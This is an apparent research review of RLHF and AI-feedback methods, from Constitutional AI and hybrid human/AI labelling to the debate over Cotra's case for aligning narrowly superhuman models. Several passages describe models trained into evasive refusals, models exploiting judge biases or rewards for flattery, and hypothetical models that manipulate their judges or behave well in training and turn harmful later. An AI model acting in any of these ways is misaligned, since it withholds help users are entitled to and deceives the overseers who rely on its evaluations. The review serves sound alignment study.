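In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used AI feedback to make Anthropic's assistant less harmful without any human labels for harm. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote each answer several times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. The researchers trained a model to imitate the rewritten answers.

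That model then wrote two responses to each prompt, and an AI judge chose between them using another randomly selected principle. One principle was to pick the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The AI judge produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of the labels.

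Crowdworkers found the models trained with AI feedback on harmlessness less harmful, at the same level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison was uneven because the judges' instructions had changed. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked judges only for the more harmless response, which rewarded evasive refusals. For the new test, it told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one. The result therefore doesn't show that AI judges are better than people who follow the newer instructions. It does show that AI feedback lets a developer change the instructions without collecting new human labels.

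Too much training made the model harsh, or led it to add stock phrases telling users they were valued. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, which made the trained model's responses extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. By the formula above, this stops the reward model from learning a gap wider than 0.41 from any one pair.

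The researchers had chosen their principles informally. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public instead. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

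$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. One with 90% agreement in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77 (0.90 × 0.85), so it would be included. With 99% and 60% agreement, the score falls to 0.59, and the statement would be excluded even if the first group were twice as large as the second and 86% of all voters supported it.

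The researchers then trained one model with the public constitution and one with Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful but slightly favoured Anthropic's on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

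The public model's answers to political questions were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. The public had asked for an impartial chatbot, not one that shared its views. The researchers also kept a good deal of control. They removed proposals that the training method could not implement, merged similar ones and reworded the rest as instructions to the judge. They left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

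### What developers disclose about the mix

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it calls the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the constitution in training to create synthetic data and rank responses. Anthropic also says the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed for behaviour that matches the constitution's values. These statements don't include the proportions of human and AI feedback. Human judging continues at the leading companies, as OpenAI's large contractor workforce shows.

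Open datasets show human involvement more clearly, and it varies widely. Nvidia barred the judges of HelpSteer3-Preference from using AI tools. In Skywork-Reward-V2, a large open project described below, people checked fewer than 2% of the pairs.

### Do models trained on AI labels turn out worse?

Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison of human and AI labels. They started from a small Google model, trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on labels from a larger model, PaLM 2 L, and used each for reinforcement learning. People then judged the resulting models' responses without AI help.

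| Task and measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

The starting model's responses were harmless 64% of the time. When people directly compared the model trained on AI feedback with the one trained on human feedback, they chose the AI-feedback model 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither rate differed significantly from chance.

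The AI labels did as well as those from OpenAI's closely supervised judges on summaries, and better than those from the HH-RLHF crowdworkers on harmlessness. The crowdworkers had little supervision, which may explain part of the AI's success.

Reward models trained on AI labels matched held-out human judgments less often than those trained on human labels, at 74.2% compared with 79.3% for summaries and 67.8% compared with 76.0% for helpful dialogue. Yet the finished models were equally good, so a developer who looked only at reward model accuracy would have wrongly rejected the AI labels.

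The experiments used short tasks and a small model from 2023. The researchers also used an AI judge to help choose which saved version of each trained model to test, which may have favoured versions that appeal to AI judges.

### When an AI judge also scores the result

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that an AI judge prefers a response and the probability that people do. A model trained on a biased judge's labels learns the bias, and a similar judge used to test the model then gives it higher scores for that bias.

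Suppose people find two models' responses equally good, but one model has learned a style that adds 0.5 to the AI judge's score. The AI judge will prefer that model's responses 62% of the time instead of 50%. Testing on more prompts would make the 62% estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

AI judges can also miss what a particular user wanted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared responses revised with and without the user's real complaint. The AI judge preferred those revised without it, although they fixed the user's problem less often. If the complaints had made no difference, an unbiased judge would have split about evenly. The complaints may have made the responses worse in other ways, but a judge that cannot see what the user asked for will undervalue a response that provides it.

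### Which model, and which instructions?

Developers who use AI feedback still have to choose a judge and decide what to ask it. Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of the same model family on pairs of summaries that people had already judged.

| AI judge | Agrees with people | Picks the same position after the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
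| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 62.7% | 56% |

When the models were inconsistent, the largest usually favoured the first position, while the smaller two favoured the second. Lee and colleagues compare the AI judge's 78% agreement with humans to the 73% to 77% of summaries on which OpenAI's human judges agreed with each other. The AI judge had an easier test, because Lee and colleagues had kept only pairs on which the human judge was highly confident.

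The size of the judge mattered much less to the finished model. People preferred summaries from the model trained on the largest judge's labels to the starting model's summaries 71% of the time. For the model trained on the smallest judge's labels, the figure was 68%, and the difference was not significant. In another round of human evaluation, a model trained with the same recipe as the 71% model scored 67%, so a repeat test can produce a gap of 3 points.

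How the researchers used the judge mattered more. In one version, the smallest judge scored each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. The resulting model beat the starting model 74% of the time, and people preferred it to the one trained with a reward model 60% of the time (56% after adjusting for length). The judge scores the responses the model is currently writing, whereas a reward model is trained on older ones. For helpful dialogue, training improved the model even though the judge was identical to the starting model.

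The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the results. Asking only which summary was better gave 76.1% agreement with people. Instructions that defined coherence, accuracy and coverage and asked for reasons first raised agreement to 78.0%, but adding eight worked examples to a prompt cut it to 69.8%. People preferred the model trained with the detailed instructions to the one trained with the simple instructions 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. However, the reward model trained with the simple instructions had predicted held-out human judgments more accurately (77.9% versus 74.2%). Lee and colleagues trained only one model with each prompt and call for more tests.

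Huang and colleagues ran a larger test of the same choice, using two models that differed only in the principles the AI used. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier work in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control over behaviour.

The evidence on panels of AI judges is mixed. A panel needs different judges, because one judge asked several times repeats its own biases. Bai and colleagues got a small gain from averaging five written chains of reasoning, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging 16 lowered agreement with people from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, perhaps because the randomly sampled reasoning was worse. Different models may cancel out some of each other's biases, though not those they share. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* proposes learning from human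 preferences how to weight several judges that follow different rubrics. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* reports that choosing one reward model for each prompt produced better final models than using the same one throughout or averaging several.

### Sending each pair to a person or an AI

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together. The final model trained with it beat the starting model 71% of the time, no better than the 74% with human labels alone. Humans and the AI labeled the same data, but a developer can instead assign each pair to whichever judge is better at it.

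*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called HyPER to do this. The team first collected MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs labeled by experts, non-experts and GPT-4, so researchers can compare the three kinds of judge on the same pairs.

HyPER works in four steps:

1. It describes each pair by features such as the length of the prompt, the similarity of the two responses and the complexity of the request.
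2. The researchers make many versions of the dataset, each with a different selection of pairs labelled by people and the rest by GPT-4. They train a reward model on each version and record its RewardBench score.
3. A simple regression learns to predict that score from the number of pairs with each feature that went to people.
4. The regression then predicts the scores of many new mixtures without training a reward model on each, and the developer uses the mixture with the highest prediction.

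The chosen mixtures of human and AI labels beat purely human and purely AI labels by 7% to 13% on RewardBench. In *Hybrid preferences*, a post for the research institute Ai2, Miranda (2024) reports that using human labels for only about 37% of the pairs in MultiPref was enough to beat using them for all the pairs. The method also worked on other datasets, including HelpSteer2.

Human labels helped most on response pairs whose prompts were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple pairs may not need a human judge, and that the most complex pairs may be at least as hard for people as for the AI.

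The researchers used RewardBench both to choose the mixture and to measure the result, and GPT-4 supplied some of RewardBench's answers as well as the AI labels, so the gain may be inflated. When they used the reward models to pick the best of several responses on other benchmarks, the gain was only 2% to 3%. HyPER chooses only between people and an AI, so it gives no guidance on when to pay for experts.

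The choice of human judges still matters when human and AI judgments are mixed. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the traits that judges rewarded in three datasets. Judges in MultiPref and PRISM favoured polite responses, while voters on a public chatbot-testing site did not.

### Extending a small set that people have checked

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from 40 million public preference pairs, most of them written and labelled by AI models. Fewer than 20 people checked a small share of these pairs. The paper reports under 500,000 checked pairs, but its stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for nine months implies about 100,000. The researchers then used the human labels to guide AI judges in eight rounds.

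In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. Where it was wrong or unsure, they looked for similar unchecked pairs. If the reward model gave the human-preferred response a probability of $p$, the number of similar pairs they added was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

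Each mistake therefore added eight new pairs, each correct answer at 60% confidence added four, and each one at 90% added one. Several AI models labelled the new pairs after reading similar examples with human labels, and the researchers combined the models' labels. After the eight rounds, no people took part. The researchers used two reward models, one trained only on human-checked pairs, to help decide which of the remaining millions to keep, and ended up with 26 million pairs.

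The researchers repeated the eight rounds without human labels to find out what the people had contributed. The scores are averages over several reward model benchmarks.

| How the researchers filtered the pairs | Score after eight rounds |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 72.2 |
| AI judges without human guidance | 74.2 |
| The same, with rejected pairs reversed and kept | 74.5 |
| People and AI judges guided by them | 79.0 |
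| The same, with rejected pairs reversed and kept | 83.0 |

Human guidance added about 5 points, and more when the developers reversed bad labels instead of discarding them. But the people providing it had help. In a separate test on the first round, judges who saw only the conversation and two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, less than the variation between the researchers' groups of pairs. The gain rose to 1.1 points when judges also saw AI-written notes on what to look for, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well.

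The new reward models produced better chatbots than older ones did. After reinforcement learning with the best new 8-billion-parameter reward model, a Llama model averaged 40.9 on four tests, compared with 31.6 with the team's previous reward model of the same size. This gain can't be credited to the human checks alone, because AI judges score the tests and the older reward model was trained on different data. In a separate comparison with fresh human judgments, the new reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, while GPT-4o agreed with them 74.3% of the time.

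Most of the AI judges were models from 2024 and 2025. Today's models are much stronger, so AI labels without human guidance would probably do better now, especially on questions with checkable answers.

### Where people still add information

Liu and colleagues also had different judges label the human-checked pairs again and measured how often they matched the original labels.

| Who labelled the pairs again | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
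|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People working alone beat unaided AI judges by 6 points on objective questions and by 13 on subjective ones, such as which of two poems is better. The original labels came from people who followed the team's own guidelines, so the table measures agreement with that team's standard. The team also skipped pairs its judges could not decide on, so the subjective questions here are more clear-cut than real ones. The larger gap on subjective questions is still to be expected, because a model cannot look up the answer to a question of taste.

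Liu and colleagues found that AI models with tools judged mathematics and code faster and more reliably than the study's human judges, few of whom were experts. Unaided people mostly add noise when they compare pairs of responses on these subjects. But Lee and colleagues argue that trained experts should set the standard in areas such as medicine and law, where a biased model can do serious harm.

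An overall agreement rate can hide the kinds of prompts on which an AI judge fails. Suppose it matches people on 95% of factual prompts but only 40% of prompts about religion, and a fifth of the prompts are about religion. Its overall agreement is 84%, higher than most human judges achieve with each other. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, $6,700 buys about 112,000 AI labels or 10,000 human ones. The AI labels are the better purchase for factual prompts, since a few random errors do little harm in training. But more AI labels on religious prompts would only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model. To find such failures, the developer needs enough human labels on each kind of prompt to measure agreement separately.

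## Does building shared tools and practices in advance speed up safety work?

A research group that wants to train a model on human labels has to find and train judges, write the questions, check the answers and set up the training software. If other groups have already done and published much of this work, the study should take less time. Ajeya Cotra made this argument in March 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, which urged safety researchers to practise on the language models available at the time.

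### Cotra's argument

Cotra expected that successfully aligning powerful AI would probably involve learning from human demonstrations or feedback and using models to improve on unaided human judgment. If so, small decisions about implementation will affect how well alignment works. Cotra's examples were which judges to select, how much training and practice they get, what questions they answer, how to combine and check their answers, whether ready-made models can help them, and whether researchers have a platform that collects good feedback "at the push of a button". Researchers who try to get the best out of today's models have to settle these details, and can pass on the tools and habits they develop.

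Cotra thought that most of this know-how would appear eventually without a special effort, so the benefit is having it earlier and in better form. Having it earlier matters more if little time remains before very powerful AI arrives. A good practice that arrives a year early gives researchers 10% more time to use it if they would otherwise have had ten years, and 100% more if they would have had one.

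Cotra attributed a third to three quarters of the value of such work to the chance of finding or testing a long-term solution to alignment, and the rest to know-how and to having more helpful AI assistants in the meantime.

Cotra also gave an example of work that needed someone to push for it, OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts. Paul Christiano, who led the project, was motivated by long-term risks from AI. Cotra thought it reasonably likely that without him, no human feedback paper of similar scale and quality would have appeared for "another year or so". This is a guess by someone who knew the people involved, and it can't be tested.

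### What outsiders can use now

Training software is the best supplied of these shared tools. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) names Colossal-AI as one of the first projects to publish a complete RLHF pipeline, from collecting data to reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's TRL is one of the most widely used libraries today. *TRL v1.0* (2026), also from Hugging Face, reports that the library implements more than 75 post-training methods and has 3 million downloads a month, about 30 times as many as verl, a rival that can train much larger models. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems also install software. A more direct sign of use is that Hugging Face's site holds more than 130,000 public models trained with TRL, according to a post by qgallouedec, who announces the library's releases.

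Public preference datasets save judges' time. Scheurer and colleagues measured 62 seconds per comparison for summaries. At that rate, collecting the comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset again would take about 4,000 hours, not counting the time to recruit the judges and write their instructions.

Some groups also publish whole recipes. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, ending with RLHF. The team used open software and public data and hired no new judges. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate from 38.6% to 53.0% on a test of creative writing, and from 83.1% to 89.1% on a test of hard user questions. Few academic groups could repeat the full process, since the imitation stage alone ran on 512 graphics processors.

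Researchers can also test a reward model on public benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, and hire judges through Prolific, Upwork or a labelling company. Commercial suppliers are probably the closest thing to Cotra's push-button platform. But a supplier's practices affect the data, as Nvidia's researchers suspected when one firm's judges gave more hedged verdicts than another's.

These resources are least complete where Cotra's list was most specific. Chang and colleagues hired no judges, so their recipe contains no advice on choosing or training them. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) traced which published reinforcement learning methods reached seven open training libraries. Thirteen recent methods are in three or more of the libraries. They address problems such as unstable training or a bias towards certain response lengths, and none changes how researchers collect or check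 human judgments.

### What companies keep to themselves

The public knows how contractors judge ChatGPT's replies in 2026 largely because someone leaked the instructions to 404 Media. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping contractors from learning how to hide their use of AI. But they also keep ordinary details secret, such as how they word their questions or what share of their labels comes from people.

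Chang and colleagues complain that the post-training sections of technical reports seldom include enough detail for another team to repeat the work. Pan read the reports of 13 large open-weight models. Seven describe training on the developer's in-house system, and only four name one of the seven shared libraries. OpenAI's report on its gpt-oss model gives no detail about the reinforcement learning method. These developers are among the more open ones, since they released their models.

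Companies also publish few tests of one method against another. The most direct public tests of ratings against pairwise comparisons came from Nvidia in 2024, and those of human against AI labels came from Google in 2023. Both companies used models that are now old. A company that has run newer tests has little reason to publish them. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* argues that disclosing such details would help the safety community understand RLHF and track progress on its problems.

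### How much time do shared tools save?

No one seems to have run a controlled comparison of similar teams doing the same safety study with and without shared tools, or measured how much sooner safety studies appear because a dataset or library exists. The available evidence comes from records of how software and data spread, and from researchers' own accounts.

Pan found that new methods can reach shared libraries quickly. GSPO, a reinforcement learning method published in July 2025, reached TRL three days later and four other libraries within a week. Among recent methods that reached at least one library, the median delay after publication was 30 days. Once a method is in a library, a researcher can try it by changing a setting instead of writing the code.

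But of 1,598 general methods proposed in papers, only 37 had reached a library by October 2026. Libraries adopted five to seven methods within 180 days from each quarter's papers, even as the number of papers per quarter grew from 72 to 386. The adopted methods were no more likely to come with published code, since 44% of papers released it in both the adopted group and the rest. Pan measured what the libraries contain, not how often people use it, and covered reinforcement learning methods in general, with no separate count for safety research.

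It is easy to find studies that reuse shared tools, but hard to estimate how much time this saves. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) tests a training method on making a model less toxic, using an example that Hugging Face publishes with TRL. It took the reward model, test classifier and response length from that example, as an earlier study had done. The researchers still had to rewrite the main training loop because they needed a score for each training example and wanted to use it during training. They also tested on different prompts from the earlier study, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable despite the shared starting point.

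Training speed also depends on the choice of library. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that, when training the same 7-billion-parameter model, a single graphics processor handled 4,600 tokens per second on one task and 1,500 on another with verl, compared with 1,854 and 730 with TRL. A training run that takes a day with verl would therefore take two to two and a half days with TRL. Hugging Face has since revised TRL, so the gap may have changed.

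Publication dates give a rough idea of whether shared datasets speed up safety work. Anthropic published HH-RLHF in 2022, and by the end of 2023 Sharma et al. and Siththaranjan et al. had used it in the analyses described earlier. Community Alignment came out in 2025, and at least two studies of values and sycophancy used it in 2026. None of these researchers had to hire judges for those analyses, though some might have done nearly as well with a smaller dataset of their own.

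Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) is the most detailed account from inside a project, and covers the early work at OpenAI. He recalls planning to apply human feedback to language models by the first half of 2018 and to prototype a more ambitious method by the end of that year. Both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. The team had to build a good deal of infrastructure for working with large language models, because colleagues were developing GPT-2 at the same time. A group that starts today can download most of that software, which must save a lot of time on this part of the work, though nobody has measured how much.

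Know-how also seems to have spread when people changed jobs. Some members of Christiano's team began applying the summarisation results to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on language models and human feedback, moved to DeepMind, which later trained Sparrow. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. This suggests that part of what Cotra wanted to build in advance is experience, which a library cannot provide.

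### When shared tools spread mistakes

A shared tool also passes on its creators' choices. For example, every study that reuses the HH-RLHF dataset inherits its bias toward evasive refusals and its doubtful labels unless the researchers correct them.

Default settings in shared tools can also affect safety results. Pan reports that TRL, a training library, turns off the KL penalty by default. This penalty keeps a model close to its starting point. Leaving it off may suit mathematics, where a program can check the answer. But a safety researcher who trains on a learned reward model without noticing the default loses one protection against over-optimisation, and may mistake the result for a flaw in the human judgments.

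In June 2025, a developer wrote a correction to the way this penalty guides training in NVIDIA's NeMo-RL library, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, the library began applying the correction to every run that uses the penalty. Users who compare results from before and after the change may be comparing slightly different methods.

Tools built too early may also go unused. Early on, the developers of Hugging Face's TRL library wrote a general "Judge" component to unify the ways of evaluating model responses. Hardly anyone used it, because it did not match how people evaluated models in practice. Reward models looked essential when PPO was the standard method, became optional with DPO, and then partly gave way to programs that check answers. The developers now write separate code for each method, even if much of it is repeated, because shared structures have become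 obsolete so quickly.

Judges' preference for long answers and for agreement appears in datasets collected years apart, with different models and training methods. Findings about judges, including careful studies of how to word a question, may therefore stay useful after the software used to produce them is out of date.

### Would companies have built it anyway?

Evan Hubinger, then an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), read a draft of Cotra's post and thought the know-how was reasonably likely to appear by default. Hubinger also worried that researchers told to make a model useful would spend most of their time on product engineering and learn little about alignment. Cotra agreed that most of the benefits would come by default but argued that a push from people concerned about long-term risk could bring them sooner, guessing that the work would otherwise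 take a couple more years to appear.

The published post adds that commercial teams have different aims from safety researchers. Commercial teams pick tasks where progress is easy, hire the best judges they can find, use shortcuts that work in only one field, and often improve results by making the model larger. Safety researchers would choose harder tasks and look for methods that still work when the judges know less than the model.

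For training software, Hubinger's expectation has held up well. TRL's first version predates the 2021 post and even OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper. Companies now maintain most of the leading libraries, such as ByteDance's verl. Christiano also accepts that RLHF was certain to come "sooner or later", though that is compatible with Cotra's guess that it came about a year early.

Companies have learned how to manage human judges, but they have kept much of that knowledge private. OpenAI must have learned a great deal about training and checking its many contractors, and outside researchers can read about only some of this in papers and leaks. A safety funder today would therefore add more by testing such practices in public, where others can use the results, than by inventing them.

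### Did RLHF research speed up AI in general?

Better tools for human feedback make models more useful, which attracts money and could bring dangerous systems closer. Cotra responded that AI as a whole received about 100 times as much money as the kind of alignment work Cotra's post proposed. Each extra dollar spent on that work would have to attract about $100 of new AI investment to speed up both by the same proportion. Cotra thought this unlikely because investors were already enthusiastic, but admitted that impressive demonstrations could attract more of them.

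ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was such a demonstration. In 2023, Christiano defended the earlier research on RLHF, arguing that researchers cannot make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have put a basic solution into practice and seen how it fails. More ambitious methods, such as debate, also use the same ingredients as RLHF. Christiano wrote that training models to imitate good examples works nearly as well, so RLHF added little to companies' revenue at the time. Christiano's "wild" guess was that the RLHF research, together with other early training of language models, made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

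Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's effect on investment in AI | Probably 2% to 5% of a year's total | About $10 billion, out of $200 to $500 billion |
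| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's success | Modest, since training on good dialogues would have had a similar effect | At least half |
| Without this research | Others would have done it, or found a cruder substitute | No clear sign that others were about to |

The first row reflects a misunderstanding rather than a real disagreement. Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable until Habryka explained that it was a share of all AI investment, including spending inside companies such as Google. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether other companies would soon have produced something like ChatGPT anyway.

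By Habryka's numbers, RLHF research fails Cotra's test. Half of $10 billion is $5 billion, or 100 times $50 million, and a small team at OpenAI probably spent less than $50 million between 2017 and 2020. Christiano thinks investors would have spent most of the $5 billion a little later anyway.

Habryka noted that the only other lab with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. DeepMind's Sparrow, published about two months before ChatGPT, is a counterexample, but Irving had moved to DeepMind by then. Habryka also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023. One outside observer guessed that it had not been trained with RLHF. If so, the case suggests that imitation alone was a poor substitute.

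Christiano's most damaging concession is that the methods meant to build on RLHF, such as debate and splitting questions into parts, did not work well on GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. These methods needed models about 100 times larger than Christiano had expected. Christiano wrote that researchers "could have just waited" for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches suited to smaller models. This weakens the claim that early tools speed up later safety research, because for several years there was little research that RLHF could speed up.

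### Does practice on weaker models carry over?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was more positive about Cotra's proposal than Cotra had expected, but he warned that a method may work only under the conditions of the experiment. Experts might confirm that a model gives good answers when novices supervise it with a certain method. The same method could fail on a model that understands human psychology well enough to manipulate its judges, or on one trained much harder against their verdicts. Yudkowsky wanted researchers who report success to list the conditions their results depend on.

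Cotra accepted that practice on current models might not prevent a model from behaving well in training and turning harmful later. But she argued that milder forms of this behaviour will probably appear first, and that researchers with experience of real models will be better placed to notice and study them. A good part of the risk may also come from ordinary mistakes, such as rewarding the wrong thing, which this work addresses directly.

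Experiments since then partly support both views. Over-optimisation, which researchers measured on small models, also appears in much larger ones, so some lessons carried over. But in Google DeepMind's tests, quotations stopped helping raters who had gained practice. If such a result can change within one study, best practices prepared in advance need retesting with each generation of models and judges.

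### When good feedback tools reward good appearances

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a different problem in a comment on the post. People often cannot tell whether an answer is good, so a model trained on their judgments learns to produce answers that look good. Wentworth expected any project that measured its success only by human feedback to be useless or harmful. He also expected such projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations, because their results are optimised to impress people.

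Wentworth made an exception for sandwiching because independent experts check its results, but thought there was an 80% chance that nobody could solve it in a general way without new theory. Wentworth compared the problem to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. Although people have had centuries to solve this problem, the contract is usually worse than one written by an owner who also knows the law.

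Cotra agreed that the danger was real but thought it was too early to judge how hard the problem was, because few people had worked on it. Attempts at sandwiching might also lead to the theory that Wentworth wanted. Other participants noted that judging an answer is often much easier than finding it, especially in mathematics and physics.

Wen and colleagues later produced the effect that Wentworth described, though in a set-up that exaggerated it. A shared platform that only collects more verdicts at lower cost can therefore make outcomes worse on questions that most judges get wrong.

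### Does cheap code weaken the case for building early?

AI agents have made software much easier to write in 2026. If an agent can build a labelling interface or a training loop when a researcher needs one, there is less reason to build it years ahead and maintain it. TRL's unused "Judge" component also supports waiting, since a tool written on demand at least fits the study that needs it.

Writing code was already a small part of the work for most changes to training software. The changes that Pan studied added or altered a median of 117 lines inside the library. Getting a change reviewed was often harder. Of 28 proposed changes that had not been accepted, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days, and in 13 of those no established maintainer had replied. More proposals written by AI agents could make the queue longer. Agents may also write slightly different versions of the same method,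 and then nobody can tell whether two studies' results differ because of their judges or because of their code. A common, well-tested library becomes more useful in that case.

Hugging Face plans to make TRL easier for agents to use, with warnings that software can read and act on. One example is a warning that the rewards within a group of responses hardly differ, so the model has nothing to learn from. Such warnings can catch a broken training run, but a run that rewards flattery would look normal, because its rewards would vary and rise as they should.

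The slower part of the work still involves people. Researchers have to train and supervise human judges, at least to check the AI judges, and reading two responses takes a person about as long as it did in 2021.
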